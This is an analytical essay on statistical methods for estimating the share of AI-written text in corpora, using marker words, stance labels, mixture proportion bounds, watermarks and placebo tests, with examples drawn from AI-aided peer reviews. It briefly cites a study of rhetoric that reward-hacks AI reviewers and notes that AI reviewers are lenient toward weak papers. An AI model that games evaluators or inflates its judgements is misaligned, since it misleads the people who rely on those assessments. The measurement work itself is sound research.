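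They treat these figures as estimates of α, not just lower bounds. With the best pools, nearly every text usually contains a pool word. If AI texts are a large part of the corpus, nearly all of them must contain one too, so q is close to 1 and replacing it with 1 changes little.

The researchers checked this step by simulating 100,000 texts with 500 marker words, each 1.5 to 6 times as common in AI text as in human text, and varying the AI share from zero to 100%. The estimate was always within two percentage points of the truth. This is good evidence that pooling works when there are many markers and p is known. But the simulated words occurred independently, and because human vocabulary didn't change between the "before" and "after" texts, the simulation did not test the extrapolation from 2022 to 2025.

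Choosing the highest bound can also inflate the result, because a pool may produce the highest bound partly by chance. Lee estimated 81.1% for Korean abstracts from 2026 when choosing the pool size on the same journals used for the estimate, and 72.1% when choosing it on other journals. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between journals, but it suggests that any such estimate could be several percentage points too high.

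The 89% estimate also includes papers in which a model left traces in any part of the text, so it is not the share of the biomedical literature that models wrote. In random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections.

### Has human vocabulary changed?

All of these figures assume that, without AI, human vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend. People who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, and the method would count their writing as AI-written. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compared 22.1 million words of unscripted speech from science and technology podcasts before and after ChatGPT's release. Words associated with AI became moderately more common, while their synonyms showed no consistent change. Because the speakers weren't reading from a script, they seem to have adopted some of these words themselves,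 although the researchers leave open whether AI caused the change.

There is also an effect in the other direction, since "delve" became less common in abstracts after it became known as a sign of ChatGPT. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing. They also note that their estimates broadly agree with surveys, including one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used AI to help with writing.

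I see no reason in this evidence to doubt that most of the rise comes from AI, but one of Lee's results is hard to explain. The Korean word for "structural" occurred in 15.1% of abstracts from 2026, compared with an expected 2.5%. Yet the five models Lee tested used it in at most 6% of their abstracts under any prompt. Either authors use other models or tools that produce the word more often, or people have started using it more themselves.

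### The objection by Topaz and Bahl

Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, compared how often marker words occurred in papers before and after 2022, and estimated that 57% of papers in 2025 contained AI-associated language. Topaz and Bahl (2026) replied with a letter, *Lexical change is not a calibrated measure of LLM prevalence or its determinants*. According to Lee's summary, they argued that a change in vocabulary doesn't translate into a known share of AI-written texts, and that researchers shouldn't use it to explain who uses AI and why. Siler answered in the same journal with *Interpreting a post-2022 lexical shift in academic prose*.

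Lee accepts the objection and reports a lower bound as the main result because a bound needs no calibration. This seems right for q, since the bound holds whether AI texts contain the marker words often or rarely. But the bound still requires a correct p, and the excess must come from texts that a model wrote or edited. Without that second assumption, it is only a lower bound on the share of texts whose wording has changed.

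Even valid lower bounds don't establish which of two groups has the higher AI share, because one bound may be looser than the other. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated an AI share of 85% for 2025 papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the UK. Kobak and colleagues had already warned that native English speakers may use AI just as often but be better at removing its unnatural words.

### The same bound for stance labels

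The bound is even more attractive for stance than for words, because a guess about how models choose or alter positions would be harder to defend than a guess about how people use them to edit prose. Computing the bound requires only the label shares from before 2023 and from now.

The derivation is the same for labels. In the running example, where 25% of human texts and 26.7% of the target corpus are neutral, it gives

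α ≥ (0.267 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.017/0.75 = 2.3%,

when the true AI share is 10%. The bound is correct but recovers less than a quarter of the true value, and a larger corpus wouldn't help. The shortfall comes from replacing the AI neutral share of 42% with 100%.

A single word can be almost as weak. If the AI share of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 really was 68%, then about 58% of the AI-edited ones contained "these", and the 25% bound recovers little more than a third of the true share. Words have the advantage that a researcher can pool hundreds of them, and each text has many chances to contain one. On a single proposition, a text has only one stance. Pooling labels simply adds up their shares, as in the earlier three-label example with a true AI share of 10%:

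| Pool of labels | Human (p) | AI (q) | Target (r) | Lower bound on α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 25% | 42% | 26.7% | 2.3% |
| Neutral or against | 55% | 57% | 55.2% | 0.4% |
| For or neutral | 70% | 85% | 71.5% | 5.0% |

Apart from the pool of all three labels, which covers every text and so gives no information, no other pool gives a positive bound. The best bound is half the true share. People take every position, so no pool of labels is both rare in human text and nearly universal in AI text. A pool that is common in human text could still work, as it does for words, but only if AI texts almost never took the positions left out of it. Here 15% of AI texts are against the proposition, so the pool "for or neutral" misses them.

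The bound would be tight if models never argued against the proposition. The "against" share would then fall by one-tenth, from 30% to 27%, and the bound would be exactly 10%. This might happen with a position that models refuse to defend. On ordinary questions, a model will usually argue whichever side the user requests, though how much AI stances vary with the request is a separate empirical question. The general theory of mixtures with an unknown component gives the same condition, that some kind of text must occur in human writing but never in AI writing.

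Pooling can raise the bound more when texts address several issues. If each text addresses five, the pool could be all texts that are neutral on at least one. If the running example's shares held for every issue and positions were independent across issues, this pool would cover 76% of human texts and 93% of AI texts, and the bound would rise to 7.2%. If each writer instead took the same position on all five, the bound would fall back to 2.3%. Few collections of texts discuss enough separate issues to match a list of 379 words.

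The baseline is also less reliable for stance than for style. Kobak and colleagues limited their markers to style words because events change how often subject words appear. When they pooled "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars", the share of 2021 abstracts containing at least one was 6.9 percentage points higher than expected. Read as a lower bound on AI use, that would mean a model had processed at least 6.9% of abstracts a year before ChatGPT's release. Events also affect stance, since a scandal or a new law can change many people's minds within weeks. In the running example, if the human neutral share rose from 25% to 26.7%, the method would give the same bound of 2.3% for a corpus with no AI text.

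## The case for measuring stance as an outcome of AI use

The label estimate and the lower bound use stance as evidence of how much text a model wrote. Stance can also be studied as an outcome of AI use. A researcher can first estimate the AI share from word frequencies or a detector, then test whether the AI-written texts take different positions from the human-written ones. The studies that compare reviewers' verdicts follow this order.

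The arithmetic is the two-label formula solved for a different unknown:

q − p = (r − p)/α.

In the running example, 25% of human texts and 26.7% of the target corpus are neutral. Suppose word frequencies give an estimate of 10% for α. If nothing else has changed, the AI-written tenth of the corpus accounts for the whole 1.7-point rise, so its neutral share must be 17 points higher than that of human texts. This gives an estimate of q = 42% that doesn't require prompting a model.

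However, dividing by a small α magnifies every error. With 10,000 texts, sampling error in r alone gives the 17-point gap a 95% interval of about 8 to 26 points. A change in human opinion distorts the estimate more. If the human neutral share had risen to 26%, the formula would still use the old 25% and give a gap of 26 points instead of the true 16.

Comparing AI and human texts from the same time and on the same subject avoids this problem. Peer reviews suit this comparison because several people review the same paper, and each gives a score that amounts to a stance on whether to accept it.

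### Review scores at ICLR 2026

Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran Pangram's AI-text detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used those labels to select about 9,000 papers that had one fully human and one fully AI-written review. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones.

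That is a gap of 0.30, although the paper's abstract puts it at a full point. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports a full-point gap in Pangram's data, but that gap is between the scores AI reviews gave to human-written and AI-written papers. It is also unclear whether the reviews were paired. A figure caption describes the sample as reviews of papers about language models and doesn't mention the pairing. If the reviews weren't paired, part of the gap could come from differences between the papers.

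AI-written and human reviews differed more in their reasons than in their scores. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o label the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned. AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to discuss its relevance. A study that recorded only verdicts would miss most of these differences.

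These results depend on the detector, Pangram. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, checked it by searching 159,775 comments by authors for complaints about AI-written reviews. They found 58 accused reviews, of which Pangram had classed 50 as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. In the eight cases Pangram had not flagged, the accusers offered only vague suspicions. The detector therefore seems to catch blatant cases, but this check can't show how often it misses AI text that nobody noticed.

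ICLR (2025) required reviewers to disclose AI use and take responsibility for the output. Abdulhai and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that the conference prohibited AI-generated reviews, which would give reviewers a reason to hide their use of AI and check the result carefully. Under the actual policy, some of the flagged reviews may come from people who reached their own verdict and openly had a model write it up, which would make the gap smaller.

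### The word-based estimator on reviews

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* replaces the detector with the word-based estimator. It estimates α separately for each review and each paper, and classifies the text as AI-aided if α exceeds 15%. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, AI-aided reviews gave higher scores than human reviews did, by 0.25 points for human-written papers and 0.63 points for AI-aided papers. AI-aided reviews therefore appeared to favour AI-aided papers.

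Most of that favouritism disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with both kinds of review, AI-aided reviews scored human-written papers 0.24 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-aided papers 0.34 points higher. That difference could easily be chance. The researchers' explanation is that AI-aided reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general. When another human reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-aided reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones did, but for good papers there was almost no gap. AI-aided papers made up 6.2% of the weak papers and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more from the leniency.

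The borrowed word frequencies come from computer science abstracts and a model's paraphrases of them, so they match reviews poorly. Reviewers complain and ask questions, which authors rarely do in abstracts. The abstracts also date from before November 2023, so some of the supposedly human ones may come from the first year of ChatGPT. The most serious problem is that several words typical of AI are also words of praise. A human reviewer who calls a paper "commendable" raises both the score and the estimated α, which could produce a score gap even if models had no effect on scores.

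Two findings suggest that the damage is limited. The estimator classed 15.5% of ICLR 2024 reviews as AI-aided. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona et al., 2024) reports 15.8% for the same conference, using the commercial detector GPTZero and subtracting its false-positive rate on earlier reviews. The agreement is encouraging, although the two methods may flag different reviews and the 15% cut-off is arbitrary. If praise were driving the result, accepted papers should also show a gap, but among them AI-aided reviews scored human-written papers 0.05 points lower.

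*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* provides a better reference corpus, with 788,984 AI-written reviews paired with human ones, covering eight years of submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS. Researchers could also run the estimator on reviews from before ChatGPT to see whether favourable ones get a higher α.

### Real reviews and prompted reviews

Russo Latona and colleagues found a smaller gap of 0.14 points between AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, but it still affected acceptance. When they matched papers on content and on all but one of their scores, receiving one AI-assisted review raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points.

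These gaps are small compared with what happens when a model reviews papers by itself:

| Study | Reviews | Gap over human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Russo Latona and colleagues | ICLR 2024, flagged by GPTZero | 0.14 |
| *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* | ICLR 2024 and 2025, flagged by words | 0.24 (human-written papers) |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | ICLR 2026, flagged by Pangram | 0.30 |
| *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* | GPT-4o alone, ICLR 2025 papers | 1.62 (human-written papers) |
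| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, 60 ICLR 2026 papers | 1.8 |
| Baumann and colleagues | GPT-5.1 alone, same 60 papers | 3.0 |

The scores AI reviewers give also depend on the prompt. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), five models scored papers 0.4 to 2.9 points higher than human reviewers did under a standard prompt. Under a strict prompt, three of the five scored them lower than the humans did.

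The best argument for treating stance as an outcome is that reviews generated by a model may not have the same stance as reviews people write with its help. Suppose a researcher estimated α from review scores, using GPT-4o's reviews, which score papers 1.62 points higher than human reviews, as the AI reference. If 20% of the real reviews were AI-aided and scored papers 0.24 points higher, the average score would rise by 0.048 points. Dividing by 1.62 gives an AI share of 3% instead of 20%. Measuring the gap in real reviews avoids this error because it includes the effects of how people use a model, such as asking it to be harsher or overruling its score.

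### Fitting words and labels together

Sorting texts into AI and human with a cut-off makes the stance gap look smaller than it is. In the running example, suppose that 2% of human texts and 20% of AI texts contain "meticulous", and a researcher flags every text that contains it. This flags 380 of 10,000 texts, and 53% of the flagged texts are AI-written, compared with 8% of the rest. Because both groups contain a mix of AI and human texts, their neutral shares differ by only 7.5 points, while the true gap between AI and human texts is 17 points.

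A joint model avoids the cut-off by using each text's words and label together. If text i has the words wᵢ and the label kᵢ, the log-likelihood is

L(α, p, q) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(wᵢ)p(kᵢ) + αQ(wᵢ)q(kᵢ)].

P and Q are the word distributions from reference texts, as before. The researcher chooses the α and both sets of label shares that maximize the sum. The words largely determine α, and the labels show how stance changes as texts become more likely to be AI-written. No published study appears to have fitted this model to stance labels, so what follows is a derivation.

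The 7.5-point difference in the example corresponds to a rise from 8% to 53% in the chance that a text was written by AI. Extending the line to 0% and 100% gives neutral shares of 25% for human texts and 42% for AI texts. With this one word and 10,000 texts, the estimated gap between these shares would typically be off by 5.6 points. It would be off by 1.6 points if the researcher knew who had written every text, and the error with a full vocabulary should fall between the two.

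The joint model also needs no stance baseline from before ChatGPT, because it estimates p from the target corpus. It can therefore cope with changes in human opinion. If human opinion moved and AI had no effect on stance, texts with and without "meticulous" would be equally neutral:

| Scenario | Neutral, with "meticulous" | Neutral, without | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts are 42% neutral, human texts 25% | 33.9% | 26.4% | 17 points |
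| All texts are 26.7% neutral | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0 points |
| AI has no effect, but topic affects both words and stance | 29.7% | 24.8% | 11 points |

### How topic vocabulary breaks the model

The main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that multiplying P(w) by p(k) assumes that words and label are independent once we know whether a human or an AI wrote the text. For example, a neutral human text must be as likely as any other human text to contain "meticulous", and the same must hold for AI texts.

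Now suppose the texts are comments on a planned road, and a fifth of the human comments are technical. Of the technical comments, 6% contain "meticulous" and 45% are neutral, compared with 1% and 20% of the other human comments. Overall, 2% of human comments still contain the word and 25% are neutral. Suppose also that 25% of AI comments are neutral, so AI makes no difference to stance. Most human comments that contain "meticulous" are then technical, so an unusually large share of them are neutral. The joint model attributes this to AI and estimates that 35% of AI comments and 24% of human comments are neutral, a gap of 11 points when the true gap is zero.

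Real topics can have effects of this size. In the regressions from *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, papers on learning theory scored 0.38 points higher than papers on causal reasoning, and papers on transfer learning scored 0.30 points lower. Both effects are larger than the 0.25 points associated with an AI-aided review. Each field also has its own vocabulary.

Comparing reviews of the same paper or fitting the model separately for each topic removes most of the influence of topic, but neither method corrects for words that express the stance itself, such as "unclear" in a hostile review. To handle those words, the researcher can sort the texts by label and run the word-based estimator within each group, using reference texts with the same label. In the running example, this would give an AI share of 15.7% among the 2,670 neutral texts and 7.9% among the other 7,330. About 420 of the 1,000 AI texts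 would then be neutral, so q is again 42%. The researcher can build the AI reference corpus by telling a model which side to argue, without guessing how often models take each side.

### Written by AI, altered by AI or persuaded by AI

A difference in stance between AI and human texts doesn't mean that AI changed anyone's opinion. Three quantities are easy to confuse: the share of texts that a model wrote, the share whose stance would have been different without the model, and the share that people wrote entirely themselves after a model had influenced their views.

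In the running example, a model wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 texts. If their writers would otherwise have been neutral as often as everyone else, 250 of those 1,000 texts would have been neutral instead of 420. In that case, the model changed the stance of at least 170 texts, or 1.7% of the corpus. It may have changed more, since some texts could have moved out of neutral while others moved in. But people who use AI may have held different views from the start. For example, a reviewer in a hurry may be more likely both to use a model and to give a middling score. Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't rule this out, because the reviewers are still different people. A randomised experiment can rule it out, such as the one in which Abdulhai and colleagues assigned some people to write essays with a model available and others without.

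α doesn't measure AI's influence on people who do their own writing. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used a writing assistant that researchers had set up to suggest continuations favouring one side. For each suggestion people saw on a topic, such as addiction, their essays contained 4.43 more words on that topic, 1.95 of which they had written themselves. In interviews, one participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media described accepting critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others wrote counterarguments to suggestions they had rejected.

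A perfect estimator would count the words people wrote themselves as human, even though the topic came from a model. The size of the effect is uncertain because the assistant was more opinionated than most commercial ones, and its suggestions depended on what the person had already written, so some of the influence ran from the person to the assistant. Still, the effect shows that the human texts in a corpus aren't necessarily free of AI influence. If AI had moved those writers in the same direction as the AI texts, the measured gap would understate AI's total effect on opinion.

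The most direct way to measure altered opinions is to compare what people wrote before and after using a model. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires reviewers who use a model to also submit their original assessment and their exchanges with it. If reviewers comply, researchers could count how many verdicts changed, but the low rate of disclosure of AI use in scientific papers suggests that many reviewers won't comply.

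### Errors in the AI share

People who would rather estimate α from labels can reasonably object that this approach inherits every error in the word-based share. Liang and colleagues' estimates for the EMNLP conference ranged from 11.7% using adverbs to 25.5% using nouns. If the share of neutral reviews there had risen by 1.7 points, the implied stance gap would be 14.5 points with the adverb estimate and 6.7 with the noun estimate. The researcher couldn't use the stance gap to decide between the two estimates, because calculating it already requires α. An estimate from labels alone would at least provide a separate check on the word-based one.

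How much this matters depends on the method. Suppose a detector misses half of the AI texts in the running example and never flags a human one. The estimated α falls from 10% to 5%, and dividing the 1.7-point rise by 5% gives a gap of 34 points, twice the true gap. Comparing the flagged texts directly with the unflagged ones gives 16 points, which is nearly right because the missed texts make up only about 5% of the unflagged group. But this works only if the missed texts take the same positions as the flagged ones. Their positions may well differ, since someone who rewrites a model's draft until it no longer sounds like AI has probably reconsidered the draft's position too.

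## When stance labels determine the AI share

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would narrow it down to a single value under the stated assumptions. A larger corpus reduces sampling error, but it can't make a quantity identifiable if several values fit the data equally well. The label counts in a target corpus provide only r, the observed share of each label. Whether they determine α, the AI share, depends on what the researcher knows about p and q, the label shares among human and AI texts.

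### Correct human and AI shares

If p and q are both correct, the labels determine α as long as at least one label occurs at different rates in human and AI texts, which is Ziegler and Czyż's condition. Otherwise, a corpus written entirely by models has the same label rates as one written entirely by people. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) gives the same condition for a general version of the two-label formula, in which any numerical feature of a text can replace the label. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) proves that with samples of both classes, any difference between the classes' distributions is enough to determine the share.

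A tiny difference satisfies the condition but is of little practical use, because the formula divides every error by the gap between q and p. Suppose the observed neutral share is wrong by half a percentage point, perhaps because the target corpus contains slightly more texts on a dull topic:

| Gap between human and AI neutral shares | Resulting error in α |
|---|---|
| 17 points (running example) | 2.9 points |
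| 5 points | 10 points |
| 2 points | 25 points |
| 1 point | 50 points |

Collecting more target texts can't make up for small reference corpora either. With 1,000 human and 1,000 AI reference texts, the large-sample formula from Vaz and colleagues gives a typical error of about 7 percentage points in the running example, even with unlimited target texts.

### Unknown AI shares

Now suppose the researcher knows that 25% of human texts are neutral and observes 26.7% in the target corpus, but has no trustworthy AI reference corpus. The mixture formula becomes

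α(q − 0.25) = 0.017,

which is one equation with two unknowns. An AI share of 5% fits if 59% of AI texts are neutral, and an AI share of 20% fits if 33.5% of them are. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, these pairs and many others give exactly the same count:

| AI share (α) | AI texts that are neutral (q) | Neutral human texts | Neutral AI texts | Total neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 100% | 2,443 | 227 | 2,670 |
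| 5% | 59% | 2,375 | 295 | 2,670 |
| 10% (true) | 42% | 2,250 | 420 | 2,670 |
| 20% | 33.5% | 2,000 | 670 | 2,670 |
| 100% | 26.7% | 0 | 2,670 | 2,670 |

This is a standard problem in machine learning called mixture proportion estimation, in which a researcher has samples of a mixture and of one component and wants to know how much of the mixture that component makes up. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) gives a general method for producing rival answers. If the true split is 9,000 human and 1,000 AI texts, a researcher can relabel 1,000 typical human texts, 250 of them neutral, as AI texts. The AI group then has 2,000 texts, 670 of them neutral, and the corpus as a whole is unchanged. Repeating this raises α to 100%.

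Lowering α works the same way in reverse, by moving batches of human-looking texts out of the AI pile, but this has a limit. Human texts with label k make up (1 − α)pₖ of the corpus, and they can't outnumber all the texts with that label. So (1 − α)pₖ ≤ rₖ for every label, which gives

α ≥ 1 − min(rₖ/pₖ),

where the minimum is over all labels that occur in human text. Blanchard and colleagues prove that some possible AI distribution always attains this value, so nobody can improve on the bound without a further assumption.

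In the running example, the ratio is 0.267/0.25 = 1.068 for neutral texts and 0.733/0.75 = 0.977 for the others. The smaller one gives α ≥ 2.3%. With two labels and a neutral share that has risen, the smaller ratio is always (1 − r)/(1 − p), and

1 − (1 − r)/(1 − p) = (r − p)/(1 − p),

which is the simple lower bound that researchers use for excess words. In the three-label example, the ratios are 0.996 for "for", 1.068 for "neutral" and 0.95 for "against", so the bound is 5.0%. This is the same as the best result from pooling labels, but the formula finds it without a search through the pools.

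### A stance that only people express

The lowest possible α is the true one if the AI distribution is *irreducible* with respect to the human distribution, meaning that it cannot be written as a mixture of the human distribution and another distribution. With a fixed set of stance labels, this requires at least one stance that people sometimes express and AI texts never do, so that every text with that stance is human-written.

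*Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) uses a closely related condition. It requires an *anchor set*, a region that contains at least a certain share of the known component and none of the unknown one. With a handful of labels, this is the same as irreducibility. The two conditions can differ on a continuous scale, because AI texts might become ever rarer relative to human ones towards one end without disappearing at any point. The estimate would still approach the true value as the amount of data grows, but possibly very slowly.

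Sanderson and Scott defend this kind of assumption with the example of handwritten digits. Every digit has its own anchor because some people write it so clearly that nobody could mistake it for another. Stance may have no anchor, because an anchor would have to be an opinion that nobody in the target population ever gets a model to write. Finding a single AI-written text with that opinion in the target corpus would disprove the assumption, but failing to produce one by prompting a model wouldn't confirm it, because other people may use other models and prompts. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that the condition is impossible to check without assumptions about the unseen component.

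They also work out the error when the anchor is imperfect. Let β be the largest part of the AI distribution that could pass for human text, which for labels is the smallest value of qₖ/pₖ. The lower bound then equals α(1 − β). In the running example, 58% of AI texts and 75% of human texts aren't neutral, so β is 77% and the bound recovers only 23% of the true AI share. In the three-label example, AI texts are half as likely as human texts to be against the proposition, so the bound recovers half. If only 3% of AI texts were against, compared with 30% of human texts, it would recover 90%. An imperfect anchor can therefore be useful, but the researcher needs some reason to believe it is nearly perfect.

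Yao and colleagues try to reduce this error by moving a region where the unseen component is rare into the known component, which creates an artificial anchor. In their illustration, the known component makes up 50% of the mixture, the usual methods estimate 70%, and this regrouping brings the estimate to within about one percentage point of the truth. However, the exact construction depends on the unknown proportion, so the researcher has to approximate the construction. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) note in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* that the method doesn't necessarily converge to the true proportion even with unlimited data.

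### The same problem in watermarked text

The two-label case has a parallel in published research on watermarks. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a developer builds into a model's output. In a green-red scheme, the software secretly divides the vocabulary into green and red words before choosing each word, and makes the green ones more likely. A teacher with the key can see whether each word of an essay is green. The teacher knows how often human writers use green words by chance, but not how often the model chose them, because that depends on the prompt and on the model's probabilities for each word.

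This is the running example without q, with "green" in place of "neutral". *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the share of watermarked words in such a text isn't identifiable. The paper still fits the model, using maximum likelihood with a small penalty on large values of the two unknowns so that there is a single answer. In simulations with up to 100,000 observations, the estimated share almost never matched the true one. For the running example, the paper's formula for the limiting estimate gives an AI share of 18% with 34% of AI texts neutral, when the true values are 10% and 42%. Both pairs fit the data perfectly, and the method picks the first only because of the penalty. A stance study that estimated α and q together from one label per text would have the same problem, and its narrow confidence interval would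 not reflect it.

Other watermarks avoid the problem because they give each word a score instead of a yes/no label. With the Gumbel-max watermark, for example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in human text but tend to be high in watermarked text. Very low scores are extremely rare in watermarked text compared with human text, so they serve as an approximate anchor. Li and colleagues' simplest estimator is one minus the ratio of the observed share of very low scores to the share expected in human text, which is again 1 − rₖ/pₖ. In simulations with a million words, its average error ranged from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. An estimator that also used a sample of watermarked text had an average error of about 0.1 points.

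A graded stance score might help in the same way. Suppose 30% of human texts oppose a proposition, 25% mildly and 5% vehemently, while AI texts sometimes oppose it mildly but never vehemently. With a 10% AI share, vehement texts would fall from 5% to 4.5% of the corpus, and the bound would be exactly 10% instead of the 5% from the broader label. However, vehement texts would be few. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, the estimate would depend on finding 450 of them instead of 500, and it would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. The assumption that AI texts are never vehement would also fail if even a few users asked a model for an angry letter.

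### When people change their minds

The lower bound and the full label formula both depend on p. If the human neutral share has changed by δ since the human reference texts were written, the estimate becomes

α + (1 − α)δ/(q − p).

If AI texts have shifted by the same amount, or α is close to zero, the added error is δ/(q − p). With the 17-point gap in the running example, a two-point rise in the neutral share adds 2/17, or about 12 points, so a corpus with no AI text would appear to have an AI share of 12%. If the true share were 10% and only human opinion had moved, the estimate would be 21%. A shift in the other direction hides AI use. With the same true share of 10%, a fall in the human neutral share from 25% to 23.1% would reduce the estimate to zero.

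More data of the same kind can't correct this. If a corpus is 26.7% neutral, a tenth of its texts could be AI-written with human opinion unchanged, or it could contain no AI text and human neutrality could have risen by 1.7 points. Using three or more labels can reveal some changes in human opinion, because the human, AI and target shares must lie on a straight line if human opinion hasn't changed. Vaz and colleagues provide a formal test of whether a feature behaves as their estimator requires. But human opinion can also move along that line. In the three-label example, AI texts are more often neutral and less often against the proposition than human texts. Suppose no AI is in use, but some opponents lose interest in the dispute, and human opinion moves from 45% for, 25% neutral and 30% against to 44.8%, 26.7% and 28.5%. A corpus with unchanged human opinion and 10% AI text would have the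 same percentages, so this corpus would pass the test.

Human vocabulary also changes, but slowly compared with the effect of AI. *ChatGPT "contamination"* (2024), a study of marker words in the scholarly literature, found that the frequency of articles with such words rose by an average of 1.1% or 2.1% a year from 2014 to 2022, depending on the word list. The later increase was far larger. The contrast is much smaller for stance. If the human neutral share grew at those rates, it would rise from 25% to 26.7% in three to six years, and a researcher could not distinguish this from the effect of the 10% AI share.

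### Placebo runs on earlier years

Researchers can measure how much such changes matter by running the estimator on texts from before ChatGPT, where any estimated AI share is an error. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* did this with publications from 2021.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran this check on the word-based estimator, using computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. It gave an AI share of 1.9% for ordinary research papers and 13.1% for review papers, which included surveys and position papers. The two groups therefore differed by 11 points before ChatGPT existed. Without this check, Elazar and Antoniak might have concluded that AI use was far more common in reviews. Pangram flagged none of the earlier papers they ran through it, which supports reading the 13.1% as an error of the estimator, although some authors may have used older writing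 tools.

They corrected the later estimates with a method that epidemiologists use to adjust for false positives in disease screening. In its simplest form, where f is the placebo estimate and the test misses no AI text, the corrected share is

(estimate − f)/(1 − f).

After Elazar and Antoniak's correction, the estimates for 2025 were 28.2% for review papers and 18.9% for others. They acknowledge that the correction assumes the error stays the same over time and doesn't depend on actual AI use.

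The same correction works for stance labels if human opinion has stopped changing. Suppose the human neutral share was 25% in the reference years and 26% by 2022. A placebo run on 2022 then gives f = 5.9%. If the human share has stayed at 26% since then and the true AI share is 10%, the correction lowers the estimate from 15.3% to 10%. If the human share has instead risen further to 27%, the corrected estimate is 15.6%, even though the true AI share is still 10%.

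A useful placebo run should therefore cover as long a period as the real application. Liang tested the word-based estimator on scientific papers over a gap of about two years from the reference texts, but applied it over a gap of more than four. For stance, a researcher who wants to use reference texts from 2022 on a corpus from 2026 could first try texts from 2018 on a corpus from 2022, then repeat the test with other pairs of years and other topics. These tests should allow negative estimates, because cutting them off at zero would hide any change of opinion that lowers the estimate.

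The spread of the placebo estimates shows how large an estimate must be to count as evidence of AI use. Liang and colleagues used their validation runs on text with no AI this way. Their later estimates for ICLR and NeurIPS were significantly above the estimates for validation sets with a 5% AI share. They reported no significant increase for the *Nature* journals, where the estimates from both before and after ChatGPT were within the margin of error of the runs on text with no AI. If placebo runs with stance labels produced AI shares of up to 8%, an estimate of 10% would be weak evidence of AI use.

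Placebo runs also barely test q, the stance shares assumed for AI text. If human opinion is stable, the estimate for an earlier year is zero whatever value of q the researcher uses. Someone who assumed that 30% of AI texts were neutral, when the true figure is 42%, would pass the placebo test and then estimate an AI share of 34% instead of 10%. Placebo runs on earlier years also cannot detect a change in human opinion after 2022, including one that AI caused among people who do their own writing.

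### Corpora with different AI shares

Comparing two target corpora gives the ratio of their AI shares even when q is unknown, provided that human text has the same label shares in both corpora and so does AI text. Suppose human text is 25% neutral, one corpus is 26.7% neutral, and the other is 31.8% neutral. The increases over human text are 1.7 and 6.8 points, so the second corpus has four times the AI share of the first. But the shares themselves could be 10% and 40%, or 5% and 20%.

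The reference corpus may itself contain AI text, as a collection from 2023 easily could. Blanchard and colleagues show that two contaminated corpora still have a unique solution if the total contamination is below 100% and each component has its own anchor. For stance, the anchors would have to be one position that only people express and another that only AI texts express. The second is even less plausible than the first, since people take almost every position that a model might.

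### Several issues in the same text

Correlations between texts' positions on different issues can identify α without any anchor. Suppose each text addresses two issues, such as the cost and the route of a planned road, and that 25% of human texts and 42% of AI texts are neutral on each. Suppose also that within each group, texts that are neutral about the cost are no more likely than others to be neutral about the route. Mixing the two groups creates a correlation, because a text that is neutral on one issue is more likely to be AI-written and therefore more likely to be neutral on the other.

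With a 10% AI share, 26.7% of the corpus is neutral on each issue and 7.39% on both, compared with 7.13% if the positions were independent in the corpus as a whole. Write p₁₂ and r₁₂ for the human and target shares that are neutral on both issues, and use the subscripts 1 and 2 for the separate issues. Subtracting the human texts leaves the AI ones, so independence among AI texts gives

α[r₁₂ − (1 − α)p₁₂] = [r₁ − (1 − α)p₁][r₂ − (1 − α)p₂].

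Everything in this equation except α can be measured from the target corpus and the human reference. In the example, the only solution is α = 10%, which gives q = 42%.

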